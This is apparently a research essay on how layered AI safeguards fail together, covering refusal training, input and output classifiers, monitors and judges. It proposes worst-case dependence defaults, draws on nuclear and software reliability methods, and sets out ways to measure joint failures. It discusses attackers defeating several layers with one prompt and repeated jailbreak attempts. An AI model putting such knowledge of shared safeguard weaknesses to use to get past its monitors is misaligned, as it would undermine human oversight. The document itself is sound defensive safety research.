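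Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. The coders in the original team had narrow assignments, so some of their neglect came from following instructions. The experiment covers only Claude models, and it compares whole teams, so it gives no joint failure rate for any pair of checks.

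Any method that starts from individual failure rates can understate the risk if those rates were measured with each safeguard working alone. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful cases when working alone. The Fréchet upper bound on the share that both miss is then 10%. But if each reviewer relies on the other and misses 25% when they work together, up to 25% of harmful cases could get past both. The Fréchet bounds still hold, but only for failure rates measured while both reviewers are in place.

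### Alignment techniques that depend on the same conditions

For methods of training a safe model, there are so far only arguments about shared failures. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai examined seven techniques:

- training on human feedback
- training on AI feedback
- debate between AI systems
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model
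- iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person supervises a hard task by splitting it among weaker AI systems
- representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activations
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act

They consider seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. For example, developers may be unwilling to accept the cost or loss of performance that safety requires, or AI capabilities may advance so far or so suddenly that a technique stops working. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these conditions, though with notable variation.

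This qualitative analysis can't show where the joint failure rate of any pair of techniques falls between the product and the maximum. Two techniques may both be vulnerable to a sudden jump in capabilities, but their joint failure rate depends on how likely the jump is and how often each would fail after it. Some overlaps may never matter in practice, because not all the techniques can work in the same system. Debate and amplification assume that a model learns its capabilities and alignment in the same process, while most current developers add alignment after pretraining.

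Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the others, even if it fails more often. The monitor and judge results partly support this. The mixed group of judges did better on one dataset because its members failed in different conditions, but on the other dataset the weaker judges' extra errors outweighed that benefit.

### What remains unmeasured

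None of these studies ran the layers of a deployed frontier system on the same harmful requests and counted the joint failures. Hossain and colleagues tested frontier models, but as judges of other models' answers. Karne tested real monitors, but with open models, and Bhardwaj and colleagues' main experiment used mid-sized open models on business tasks. Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled a complete stack of safeguards, but around two models from 2023.

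The measured failure rates are also far higher than those of a strong stack, which may depend on layers that miss one request in a hundred or a thousand. Apart from the small Grok test and the generated programs, every pair had a layer that failed at least 8% of the time, and many layers failed on a third of cases or more. When failures are rare, even slight dependence can multiply the joint rate many times. These results don't show whether a pair with a position of 50% at high failure rates would have the same position at low ones. The requests that still defeat very good layers could be unusually hard for both layers in a pair, or each layer could fail for reasons unrelated to the other's.

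Most of the results concern pairs of safeguards, but three or more layers can fail together far more often than would be expected from their pairwise rates. Karne's stack of seven monitors is a rare case where someone counted what got past a larger group. However, those counts came from fixed requests, with no attacker adapting to the monitors.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, predicts that a human reviewer who sees a machine's verdict before forming an opinion will share more of the machine's mistakes, and proposes an experiment to test this. Studies have measured correlated errors between pairs of generated programs and between models that judge each other, but Ghanem notes that nobody has directly measured them across all three roles when related AI models write, defend and test software.

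Ghanem would measure dependence by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the product of the individual failure rates, and would repeat the measurement whenever either model changes. There is little evidence on how much this ratio changes between versions of a frontier model.

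## Whether worst-case dependence is a defensible default

No study has yet counted joint failures in a deployed frontier stack, so anyone judging such a stack has to start from an assumption about them. The most cautious assumption is that every request the best layer misses also gets past all the others. For redundant stacks, the default is then to treat the failure rate of the best single layer as the failure rate of the whole stack until joint evidence justifies a lower figure. Joint evidence could be a test of the whole stack, data on pairs of layers, or a well-supported limit on shared causes of failure. For the example stack, the default gives a failure rate of 2%.

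For components in series, the equivalent default is to add the failure rates, which raises the estimate for the example stack only slightly, from 16.2% under independence to 17%. The dispute is therefore about redundant layers, where the default can be hundreds of times higher than the product of the failure rates.

### Reasons to credit only the best layer

Assuming worst-case dependence can't understate the risk of a redundant stack if the best layer's failure rate is accurate for the requests that arrive. Any rule that uses only the layers' individual failure rates and gives a lower figure can understate the risk, because some pattern of failures consistent with those rates reaches the Fréchet maximum.

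Assuming worst-case dependence also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has the layers, the logs and the test requests. This burden is often easy to meet. To lower the credited risk of the example stack from 2% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 600 trials of the whole stack without a failure. The stack would pass this test 94% of the time if its layers failed independently, but less than 3% of the time if they all missed the same 0.6% of requests, the lowest joint rate consistent with the pair data in the earlier example. A developer whose layers are nearly independent can therefore justify a lower risk figure quickly. The burden becomes hard to meet when the target is one in a million, because nobody can run three million representative trials after every update.

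Nested failures are also plausible for some stacks. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* points out that combining techniques with exactly the same failure modes would provide no extra protection. Two copies of Mistral Small came close to this in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment, 96% of the way from independence to the worst case.

Attackers are another reason to expect safeguards to fail together. When the magazine Foom reported on the alignment study, a reader objected that correlations between failure modes hardly matter against an intelligent adversary, who can make normally unrelated failures happen together. The objection is partly right, because an attacker who finds one prompt that defeats every layer can keep sending it. But the attacker still has to find such a prompt, and few may exist even if each layer is easy to defeat alone.

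Nested failures are far from universal. In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) took Knight and Leveson's 27 programs and paired each one from Virginia with each one from Irvine. In 72 of the 162 pairs, at least one program never failed. In the other 90, both programs failed on some inputs, but only 36 pairs ever failed on the same input. On average, a pair failed together with probability 0.0000109, which is 30 times the product of the two universities' average failure rates but 64 times lower than the average for a single program. An assessor who credited only the better program in each pair would have missed much of this improvement.

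### Does the default discourage useful layers?

Under the worst-case default, adding a weaker layer to the example stack or improving refusal training does not improve the risk bound, so a developer who wants a better figure might spend the whole safety budget on the output classifier. The stack would then depend heavily on one layer and on one measurement being right.

Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring several layers without letting developers multiply the layers' failure rates together. Safety engineers already set requirements of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. A single layer would not meet that goal, however low its failure rate. According to Popov and colleagues, the automotive standard ISO 26262 lists diverse design as "highly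 recommended" for systems at its most demanding safety level.

A weaker layer can also earn credit under worst-case dependence if nobody is sure which layer is best. Popov and colleagues consider two versions of a program whose true failure rates are unknown. The pair can't fail more often than either version, so its failure rate exceeds a limit *q* only if both versions' rates do. If the two projects' results are independent, then

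$$P(\text{pair's rate}>q)\;\le\;P(\text{A's rate}>q)\times P(\text{B's rate}>q)$$

This holds even if the other version fails whenever the better one does. It assumes independence between how good the two versions turn out to be, which is much weaker than assuming independence between their failures on particular inputs.

Suppose a developer thinks that each of two output classifiers has a 20% chance of having a true miss rate above 3% in deployment. With either classifier alone, the chance of exceeding the 3% limit is 20%. With both, it is at most 4%, even if their failures are nested, because the second classifier can keep the system within the limit when the developer is wrong about the first.

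The same reasoning shows how redundancy can make a demanding target easier to reach. To be 90% sure that a system meets a limit, a developer could build one version with a 90% chance of meeting it, two with a 68% chance each, or three with a 54% chance each. (Popov and colleagues print 46% for three versions, but that is the highest chance of *missing* the limit that each version can have.)

For AI safeguards, the weak assumption is that the layers' rates are independent. If the developer measured both classifiers with the same lenient grader, or if the same change in traffic would make both perform worse, the chance that both exceed 3% could be as high as 20%. A developer who wants this kind of credit should therefore use separate graders and test sets as well as different classifiers.

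### Information, delay and the cost of caution

Critics also object that the default discards information. An engineer who knows that two classifiers use different training data, base models and features has some reason to expect fewer joint failures. The default ignores this knowledge until the developer turns it into a limit on dependence or on the frequency of shared causes. Developers can do that with a stated degree of doubt using Littlewood and Povyakalo's method, but the resulting figure limits only the *expected* failure rate. A regulator could accept such a figure as joint evidence if the stated doubt had its own justification; otherwise the developer's confidence would replace the missing measurement.

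A more serious objection is that the default could block systems that are safe enough. With a limit of 1%, the default rejects the example stack even if its true failure rate is 0.05%. About 300 trials without a failure would reverse that decision, so the delay is short. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 such trials, and even a stack ten times better than the limit might fail one of them. For very strict limits, the default can keep a good system out of use for a long time, and whether that is acceptable depends on what people lose by waiting.

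How much the worst-case assumption raises the risk estimate also depends on what else is in the fault tree. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) calculated the worst case for combinations of components that might share a cause of failure. In a number of systems, this hardly changed the estimated probability of system failure, because most of it came from a single component that could cause the system to fail on its own. Analysts needed a more precise estimate only where the worst case made a difference. An AI developer can likewise use the worst-case default as a quick check on whether dependence matters to the decision.

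### Problems with choosing by the worst case

Γ-maximin, a rule from the literature on imprecise probability, is to choose the option with the best worst-case expected result. Here, that means choosing the stack with the lowest worst-case risk. The rule always gives an answer, although the answer is sometimes strange.

Suppose a developer can install either one classifier that misses 1.9% of harmful requests or two different classifiers that each miss 2%. Γ-maximin favours the single classifier, because the pair's worst case is 2%. But the pair does worse than the single classifier only if its joint failure rate is at least 95% of the way from independence to the worst case. A few of the pairs in the earlier studies were that dependent, including the copies of one model, but most were not.

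The minimax regret rule, which compares how much the developer could lose by making the wrong choice, gives the more sensible answer. The pair could turn out 0.1 percentage points worse than the single classifier, but the single classifier could turn out 1.9 points worse than the pair if the pair never fails together. The rule therefore favours the pair. However, adding a third option can change which of the first two it favours. A regulator also can't use the rule to determine whether either option meets an absolute limit.

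Γ-maximin can even make free information seem harmful. Suppose an incident team knows a request was harmful and could pay to check whether the input classifier missed it. The check is worth its cost only if the chance of a miss is above 5.3%. The classifier misses 5% of harmful requests, so the team should skip the check.

Now suppose the team can first look at a free log showing whether refusal training caught the request. Because nobody knows how the failures overlap, the chance that the input classifier missed the request could be anything from 0 to 50% if refusal training missed it, and anything from 0 to 5.6% if refusal training caught it. Both worst cases are above 5.3%, so a team that follows Γ-maximin will pay for the check whatever the log shows. But before looking, it considers the check a waste of money, so it would prefer not to open the log.

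Statisticians call this widening of the possible range *dilation*. The trouble comes from using two incompatible worst cases. The 50% figure requires all 50 of the input classifier's misses per thousand to be among the requests that refusal training missed, while the 5.6% figure requires none of them to be. The team can avoid this by choosing a complete plan in advance and calculating one worst case for the whole plan. Never paying for the check is as bad, in expectation, as a 5% chance of an undetected miss, while always paying is as bad as a 5.3% chance, so the team would keep to its original choice. A regulator should likewise apply the worst case once to the whole decision, rather than again at each step.

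These examples count against Γ-maximin as a general theory of choice. They are a much weaker objection to assuming worst-case dependence when limiting what a developer may claim, because a claim about one stack of safeguards doesn't require choosing between options.

### Where the default is not cautious enough

The default is cautious about dependence, but it takes the best layer's failure rate as given. If the output classifier missed 20 of 1,000 test requests, its true miss rate could easily be above 2%. The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 2.9%, so a careful assessor would start from that figure.

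Picking the best layer after seeing the results adds another error, because it favors layers whose measured miss rates are low by chance. If three layers each truly miss 5% of requests and the developer tests each on its own sample of 200, the lowest of the three measured rates will average about 3.7%. The developer can avoid this bias by choosing the layer before the test or by using an upper limit that accounts for comparing three layers.

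Testing on the wrong requests can cause a larger error than misjudging dependence. If a regulator relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's 6% miss rate for severe biology prompts, but users were sending the kind that it missed about 90% of the time, crediting only the best layer would not protect the regulator. Assuming independence with miss rates measured under attack can be more cautious than assuming the worst case with rates measured on ordinary traffic. For example, two layers that each miss 30% of an attacker's prompts would both miss 9% if they were independent, which is well above a worst-case figure of 2% from ordinary traffic.

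The default also limits only the risk per request, and an attacker can make many requests. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts can get past safeguards about half the time. If each of ten attempts has at most a 2% chance of getting past the example stack, the Fréchet bound for an OR gate again applies, and the chance that at least one succeeds is up to 20%. This assumes the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. If the attacker improves with each one, the 2% limit soon stops holding.

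### Rules between independence and the worst case

An assessor who finds 0.01% too low and 2% too high can choose among several compromise rules. The assessor can compare them by supposing that a developer adds an exact copy of the input classifier to the example stack. The copy misses the same requests as the original, so the true risk doesn't change, and a good rule should give the same estimate as before.

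| Rule | Example stack | With a copy of the input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the rates | 0.01% | 0.0005% |
| Multiply, but never claim less than 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean of the product and the worst case | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Beta factor: 10% of the best layer's misses defeat every layer | 0.21% | 0.20% |
| "High" dependence, starting with the strongest layer | 0.58% | 0.30% |
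| Ordinary average of the product and the worst case | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Credit only the best layer | 2% | 2% |

When the developer adds the useless copy, the geometric mean falls by a factor of about 4.5 and the estimate for high dependence nearly halves. An analyst who knew about the copy would assign it complete dependence instead, but might not notice that two classifiers with different names came from the same base model. The floor and the beta factor are robust to the copy, but analysts set their levels by judgement. In the earlier example with measured pairs, the true joint rate was between 0.6% and 1.2%, so both estimates would have been too low.

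#### The square-root rule

The geometric mean is the oldest of these compromises. The Reactor Safety Study used it when the worst case mattered and no better information was available. Appendices published in one volume with *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) explain the method. The upper bound on the probability of a joint failure is the smallest of the individual failure probabilities, and the lower bound is usually their product. The study then assumed that the true probability followed a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with its median at the geometric mean of the two bounds. It adjusted the bounds when there was reason to expect a value near the top or bottom of the range.

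In one example, a reactor system fails if staff miscalibrate both sets of amplifiers, and the probability of miscalibrating each set is 1 in 1,000. The probability of both errors is 1 in a million if they are independent and 1 in 1,000 if they always occur together. The analysts judged the errors to be dependent, but not strongly, so they used the geometric mean of these two probabilities, about 3 in 100,000.

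Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the arbitrariness of taking the geometric mean of two bounds "boggles the mind". Their example was the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to enter a reactor, when each failed with probability 1 in 10,000. The study they were reviewing assumed independence for its lower bound of 10⁻¹². For its upper bound of 10⁻⁶, it assumed that when one rod failed, all three did so 1% of the time. The geometric mean was 10⁻⁹. A normal distribution between the same bounds would have given about 10⁻⁶, so the choice of distribution changed the answer by a factor of several hundred.

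Lewis and colleagues also thought the lower bound was absurdly low. A later estimate supports their suspicion that the study was too optimistic about emergency shutdowns. Regulatory staff's data contained one failure, a shutdown system found inoperable during a test in Germany, which implied a failure probability of about 6 in 100,000 per demand, four to five times the study's figure. One event is weak evidence, but it suggests that the study's error was much smaller than the gap between the two curves for the control rods.

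For the example stack, the same two curves give 0.14% and 1.0%. Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, accepted that no single curve had much justification when data were lacking. They tried several distributions between the same bounds and treated the differences among the results as part of the uncertainty. This represents the uncertainty more honestly than one curve's result does, but the answer still depends on which curves are tried.

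Samanta and Mitra also found that the geometric mean underestimates joint failure by more as the individual failure rates fall. The algebra shows why. For two layers with the same failure rate *p*, the rule gives

$$\sqrt{p\times p^2}=p\sqrt{p}$$

so the second layer misses a fraction √*p* of what gets past the first. That is 32% if each layer misses 10% of requests, 10% if each misses 1%, and 1% if each misses 1 in 10,000. The rule therefore implies that better layers share a smaller proportion of their failures. That might be true of some safeguards, but the measurements so far don't establish it.

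One argument for the rule, besides convenience, is that the geometric mean minimises the largest factor by which the estimate can be wrong if the true risk lies between the product and the worst case. For the example stack, 0.14% is at most 14 times too high or too low. The rule suits a study that needs only the right order of magnitude, as the Reactor Safety Study did, but not a decision to release an AI system if underestimating the risk is much worse than overestimating it by the same factor.

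Lewis and colleagues recommended reporting bounds instead of a single number when data are scarce, unless the bounds are too wide to be useful. The Reactor Safety Study also described a more informative alternative, in which the analyst lists the shared causes, estimates how often each occurs and how likely it is to make both components fail, and adds these contributions to the product of the components' failure probabilities. Another analyst can then dispute a particular cause, which isn't possible with a midpoint between the bounds.

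### How industries and AI developers credit layers

Chemical engineers use an all-or-nothing rule in layer-of-protection analysis, a method for deciding whether a plant has enough safeguards. A safeguard gets credit only if it works independently of whatever started the accident and of the other credited safeguards. The analysis multiplies in the full failure rate of each safeguard that qualifies and ignores the rest. For two AI classifiers with a common weakness, this gives the same answer as assuming worst-case dependence. But if two safeguards both qualified and were still modestly dependent, the product would be far too low.

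Nuclear regulators also revise how much credit they give redundant equipment for reducing risk after something goes wrong. When the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission assesses an event, analysts raise the failure probability of the deficient part. If the same deficiency could have affected the other redundant parts, they also adjust the probability of common-cause failure. An AI developer could do the same after a jailbreak. If a prompt defeats one classifier because of a weakness in its base model, the developer should reduce any credit it gives another classifier built on that model, even if no one has yet found a prompt that defeats both.

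AI developers have widely adopted layering. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks by November 2025. They describe every current risk management technique as flawed but argue that layers "can offer much stronger protection". They also note important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

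Foom reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety documents that mention defence in depth. Leonard Dung, one of the two researchers behind the alignment study, told the magazine that there had been little systematic thinking about what the approach requires. He argues that known safety techniques can all fail in the same foreseeable situations, so a company can have many layers of safeguards without the independence between them that the principle requires in nuclear engineering.

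Of the more specific proposals described earlier, SAGE and R-BED come close to assuming worst-case dependence by default, while Clymer and colleagues' safety case mostly avoids the question by testing all the layers together. No settled standard exists for choosing between these approaches. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier AI risk management lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology is changing rapidly, and that its emerging practices often differ from established frameworks.

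### Different decisions need different defaults

Popov and colleagues separate two decisions that people often confuse. At the start of a project, a developer decides whether building diverse versions is worth the money, which they compare to other business gambles. At the end, an assessor decides how reliable the finished system is. A method that usually helps may justify the investment without proving that this particular system is reliable.

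When deciding on release, an assessor can reasonably start by crediting only the best layer, provided they use an upper bound on that layer's failure rate, measured under attack and with the other layers in place. The developer can earn more credit by testing the whole stack. If the acceptable failure rate is too low for testing to confirm, the assessor has to rely partly on a judgement about shared causes of failure and should report the result with and without that judgement.

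The default is much less suitable for comparing designs, because it ignores every layer except the best. A developer can instead check whether one design beats another under independence, under the worst case and at a few levels of dependence in between. If the ranking stays the same, the developer can rely on it without knowing the true dependence. If it changes, as it does for the single classifier and the pair, the developer can work out how much dependence is needed to change it and consider whether that much is plausible.

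Using different methods can also help when the developer doesn't know which works best, even if failures are nested. Suppose that layers built by one method exceed a miss-rate limit 20% of the time and layers built by another do 40% of the time, but the developer doesn't know which method is which. Building one layer by each method gives at most an 8% chance that both exceed the limit. If two teams chose their methods at random, the chance would be up to 9%. Requiring different methods gives a lower chance unless the teams would pick the better method more than about 59% of the time. A developer who knew which method was better should use it for both layers, which would lower the chance to at most 4%, although this again assumes that the two projects' results are independent.

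Assuming either independence or worst-case dependence can mislead decisions about which layer to improve. Under independence, halving any layer's failure rate looks equally valuable, while under worst-case dependence, only improving the best layer appears to help. If all three layers of the example stack take the same effort to improve, the output classifier is the safest choice, because halving its miss rate halves both the product of the rates and the worst case. But the best layer is often the hardest to improve. If halving the miss rate of refusal training takes a tenth of the effort, the better choice depends on how many of the output classifier's misses refusal training would newly catch, and neither assumption determines that number.

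## Which dependencies to measure first

A developer can find that number by testing refusal training on the requests that the output classifier misses. A larger system has too many such numbers to measure them all. The earlier harm tree has the example stack on one pathway and two layers that miss 3% and 4% of attempts on the other. Its five layers have 26 unknown joint failure rates: ten for pairs, ten for groups of three, five for groups of four and one for all five.

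Murray and colleagues argue that risk models can guide evaluation by showing where the largest uncertainties lie. For dependence, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Calculate the lowest and highest system risk with nothing assumed about dependence.
2. Pick one unknown joint rate, substitute several plausible values, and recalculate the interval for each. A linear programme can do this for any mix of gates.
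3. Put that rate back to "unknown" and repeat for the others.
4. Rank the rates by how much they shrink the interval, or by how likely they are to settle the decision, per unit of cost.

The interval for the two-pathway tree is initially 0 to 0.05. The table gives results for two plausible values of each joint rate: the value under independence and the value halfway between that and the Fréchet maximum.

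| Joint rate measured | Interval if independent | Shrinks by | Interval if halfway | Shrinks by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers of the second pathway | 0.0012 to 0.0212 | 60% | 0.0156 to 0.0356 | 60% |
| All three layers of the first pathway | 0.0001 to 0.0301 | 40% | 0.010 to 0.040 | 40% |
| Input and output classifiers | 0 to 0.031 | 38% | 0 to 0.0405 | 19% |
| Refusal training and output classifier | 0 to 0.032 | 36% | 0 to 0.041 | 18% |
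| Refusal training and input classifier | 0 to 0.035 | 30% | 0 to 0.05 | 0% |
| Output classifier and 3% layer (across pathways) | 0 to 0.0494 | 1% | 0 to 0.0397 | 21% |

The second pathway comes first. It contributes 0.03 of the worst case, and because it has only two layers, one joint rate settles it.

The first pathway contributes the other 0.02, which is the output classifier's failure rate. Measuring how often the output classifier and another layer fail together lowers this figure unless the other layer misses everything the output classifier misses. Measuring refusal training and the input classifier together lowers it only if both fail on less than 2% of attempts. If both fail on 3%, the 2% that the output classifier misses could all be within that 3%.

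Dependence between the pathways can usually be measured later. Of the six pairs with one layer on each pathway, four can't change the interval. The pair in the last row matters only if its layers share many failures. Leaving dependence between the pathways unmeasured is also safe, because adding the two pathways' risks can't understate the total or overstate it by more than a factor of two. But leaving dependence within an AND gate unmeasured can make the risk uncertain by a factor of hundreds.

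### Pinching

Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, call this kind of substitution "pinching". The analyst pretends to know more about one input, recalculates, and measures how much uncertainty disappears:

$$\text{reduction}=100\left(1-\frac{\text{uncertainty after pinching}}{\text{uncertainty before}}\right)\%$$

The natural measure of uncertainty about a single probability is the width of its interval. For a probability box, Ferson and Tucker use the area between its two bounding curves. An analyst can pinch an input to a single value, an exact distribution, or a narrower range.

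Ferson and Tucker also pinch dependence. In one example, they add two uncertain quantities without assuming anything about how they are related. Then assuming independence reduces the uncertainty in the sum by 30.5%, almost as much as learning the exact distribution of either quantity (32.8%).

A developer will rarely expect to learn a joint rate exactly, so pinching to a range is often more realistic. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) provides an AND gate that accepts a range for the phi coefficient. The gate uses the phi identity where that gives a possible joint rate and the Fréchet limit where it doesn't. If a developer expects to show that phi for the second pathway lies between 0 and 0.3, the joint rate would lie between 0.0012 and 0.0112. The interval for the whole tree would then be 0.0012 to 0.0312, which is 40% narrower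 than before pinching, compared with 60% narrower for an exact joint rate.

The size of the reduction can depend heavily on the value chosen. When Ferson and Tucker pinched one quantity to different distributions that all fitted the evidence, the reduction ranged from 0 to 65.6%. They list gaming as a pitfall of the method, since people with different interests can choose different values. A developer should therefore publish the range of reductions instead of a single figure.

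The reductions also can't be added together. Learning that the output classifier is independent of the input classifier shrinks the interval by 38%, and learning that it is independent of refusal training shrinks it by 36%. Learning both shrinks it by only 38%, because each fact lowers the same upper limit on the probability that all three safeguards fail together.

One way to handle such overlaps is to choose measurements one at a time, keeping earlier choices in place. *Detecting and modeling worst-case dependence structures between random inputs* (Benoumechiara, Michel and colleagues, 2018) uses this kind of search to find damaging dependence. The search starts by treating the unknown pairs as independent, adds the pair whose dependence does the most harm, and then looks for the next pair to add.

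They applied the method to an industrial component that has to survive an accident. The component is at risk if the ratio of its resistance to the stress on it falls to 1. The model had six uncertain inputs and 13 pairs of inputs whose dependence was unknown. With those pairs independent, the ratio fell below about 1.8 only 1% of the time. Making just four of the pairs dependent lowered that 1.8 to about 1.1. Those four would be the first to study, although the search was limited to Gaussian copulas and could have missed a form of dependence that lowers the ratio further.

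### Why the usual importance measures don't answer this

Reliability engineers already rank the parts of a fault tree. *Birnbaum importance* is the amount by which system risk would rise if a component went from never failing to always failing. *Fussell-Vesely importance* is the share of system risk that comes from combinations of failures that include the component. Engineers commonly calculate both with independent failures:

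| Layer | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely |
|---|---|---|
| 3% layer | 0.040 | 92% |
| 4% layer | 0.030 | 92% |
| Output classifier | 0.005 | 8% |
| Input classifier | 0.002 | 8% |
| Refusal training | 0.001 | 8% |

Both measures rank the second pathway's layers highest, which happens to agree with the pinching results. But they rank individual layers, and a developer studying dependence has to choose a pair or a larger group. Fussell-Vesely importance gives all three layers of the example stack the same score, so its scores can't be used to choose among their pairs. It also attributes only 8% of the risk to the first pathway, which accounts for 40% of the worst case.

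Birnbaum importance is the slope of risk with respect to a failure rate. An input can have a steep slope and still contribute little uncertainty. In Ferson and Tucker's study of a sea dike, the strength calculation was most sensitive to wave steepness, but pinching that input removed only 3.6% of the uncertainty. Pinching a factor for model error removed 53%, although its slope was small.

*Sensitivity to Serial Dependency of Input Processes* (2016) scores a dependency by how far it can move the average result from its value under independence. The calculation keeps each input's own distribution fixed and allows dependence up to a chosen strength. For two safeguards at an AND gate, this distance is phi multiplied by the square root in the phi identity.

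A phi of 0.1 between the second pathway's layers raises the tree's risk by about 0.0033, from 0.0013 to 0.0046. The same phi between any two layers of the example stack adds between 0.0001 and 0.0003, if the third layer fails independently. A phi of 0.1 between the output classifier and the 3% layer changes the total by less than one in a million. Scoring dependencies this way suits a developer who has reason to think that dependence is weak. It would understate the effect of dependence in the first pathway if all three layers tended to fail on the same hard requests.

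### When width is the wrong target

A regulator with a limit on risk may care only about the upper end of the interval. Ranking measurements by their effect on the interval's width can then put them in the wrong order.

Suppose both layers of the second pathway miss the same 2.5% of attempts, and all three layers of the first miss the same 0.5%. Measuring the second pathway moves the interval to 0.025 to 0.045, and measuring the first moves it to 0.005 to 0.035. Measuring the second shrinks the interval more (60% against 40%) but lowers the worst case by only 0.005, compared with 0.015 for the first. If the limit is 0.04, only measuring the first pathway shows that the system passes. In this tree, ranking the pathways by how much measurement shrinks the interval gives a different order from ranking them by how much it lowers the worst case whenever the second pathway's joint rate exceeds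 the first's by more than 0.01.

The developer doesn't know these rates in advance, but can still work out which measurements could show that the system passes. With a limit of 0.025, measuring the first pathway alone could not show this, because the second might contribute 0.03. With a limit of 0.01, the developer would have to measure both.

Real data can also tighten one limit much more than the other. When Bhardwaj and colleagues added data on groups of three agents to their certificate for four agents, the lower limit on the success rate rose by 16.6 percentage points, while the upper limit fell by only 1.3. The extra data would therefore help a buyer who wants a guarantee much more than a critic trying to prove the agents unreliable.

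The lower end of the interval matters when a measurement could show that a system is too dangerous. With a limit of 2%, finding that 2.5% of attempts get past the second pathway would show that the system exceeds the limit, whatever happened on the first. Ferson and Tucker advise stopping once the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, and they find this surprisingly common even when the inputs are very uncertain.

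A more exact criterion is value of information, the decision-theory term for how much a decision is expected to improve if it is made after the measurement instead of before. If the limit were 0.06, the tree would already pass, so no joint measurement would have any value for that decision, even one that shrank the interval by 60%. To calculate the value, the developer needs a probability for each possible result and a loss for each mistake. A developer without those can pinch each rate to a low, a middle and a high value and count how many of the three values would settle the decision.

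### Testing one layer on another's misses

As in whole-stack testing, the developer can save effort by running later layers only on what an earlier one misses. For the second pathway, the developer would run the 3% layer on 10,000 representative harmful attempts, then run the 4% layer only on the roughly 300 that the first layer misses. The share of those that the 4% layer also misses is its conditional failure rate.

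Suppose it misses 60 of the 300, or 20%, which is five times its usual miss rate. The joint miss rate is then 60 in 10,000, or 0.6%, with a 95% interval of about 0.46% to 0.77%. The worst case for the whole tree falls from 5% to about 2.8%.

A rough estimate takes even fewer cases. About 60 missed cases are enough to estimate a conditional rate near 20% to within 10 percentage points, and about 250 are enough to estimate it to within 5 points.

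For the first pathway, the developer should start with the output classifier's misses, about 200 in 10,000. Testing refusal training and the input classifier on those 200 gives the joint failure rate for all three layers and for both pairs that include the output classifier. Once the developer has the three-way rate, estimating this pathway's risk doesn't require the rate for the remaining pair, refusal training and the input classifier.

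Covering both pathways this way takes 20,700 layer runs instead of 50,000. If the 4% layer is a human reviewer, it may be better to start with the first pathway. Measuring it shrinks the interval less but takes only 400 automated runs after the initial screening.

#### Missed cases that misrepresent the rest

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the archive of missed cases represents the attempts that get past the first layer. Suppose 80% of the attempts that get past the 3% layer are softly worded and 20% are in a rare language. The 4% layer misses 10% of the first kind and 60% of the second, so the true conditional rate is 20%. An archive from a red team that favored the rare language might contain equal numbers of each, which would give an estimate of 35%. An archive with no examples in that language would give 10%, half the true rate.

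A developer who knows the real proportions can correct the first archive by weighting the two groups, but this won't work for the second, which has no data on the group where most joint failures occur.

Live traffic can produce a worse bias. If the developer learns of the 3% layer's misses only when the 4% layer flags them, the 4% layer will appear to catch every one. To find the joint failures, the developer needs labels that don't depend on either layer, such as those from human review of a random sample of the traffic that both layers passed.

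Missing results can also bias the collection. When Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a Meta model, most responses were unusable, and the agent failed only 0.16% of the remaining missions. They warn that the model might well have failed the missions for which it returned nothing, so the remaining ones could be unusually easy.

### Logging every layer's verdict

Many stacks stop checking a request as soon as one layer blocks it. This saves compute, but the log then lacks the later layers' verdicts on blocked requests. Estimating phi or the later layers' overall failure rates requires those verdicts, though measuring the current joint failure rate does not.

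The missing verdicts also matter when the developer replaces the first layer. The new version will miss some requests that the old one blocked, and the log won't show whether the later layers would have caught them. The developer can avoid this gap by running the later layers even after a block and recording their verdicts without acting on them.

The extra checks take compute, but they can run later, when no user is waiting. They also require the developer to keep harmful and possibly private requests for longer. An output classifier would also need an answer to check, so the developer would have to generate a harmful one in a closed test environment or go without that measurement.

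Sampling reduces all of these burdens. A developer might record every verdict on requests that pass the first layer, and on a random one in twenty of the requests that layer blocks. Counting each sampled request twenty times gives an unbiased estimate for the blocked group, though with more random error than recording every blocked request would.

The log should also distinguish a layer that passed a request from one that never reached a verdict, for example because it timed out. Bhardwaj and colleagues label the second outcome "unevaluated" and leave it out of their reliability estimates. Doing the same for a safeguard stack could hide a common cause, since heavy traffic might make several layers time out together. If the stack lets a request through when a check times out, the developer should count the timeout as a miss when calculating system risk.

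The code that writes the log can introduce its own errors. In an early version of Bhardwaj and colleagues' software, two components stored the same data in different formats, so a rule that worked when the software enforced it silently evaluated to false when the software measured compliance. The same rule therefore produced two different compliance rates.

### When to measure again

Replacing a layer or changing its threshold makes only that layer's joint rates outdated. For example, replacing the 4% layer requires a recount of the second pathway but not the first. Updating a base model that several layers share can change all of their joint rates at once. New kinds of traffic or a newly published jailbreak can do the same even if the stack hasn't changed.

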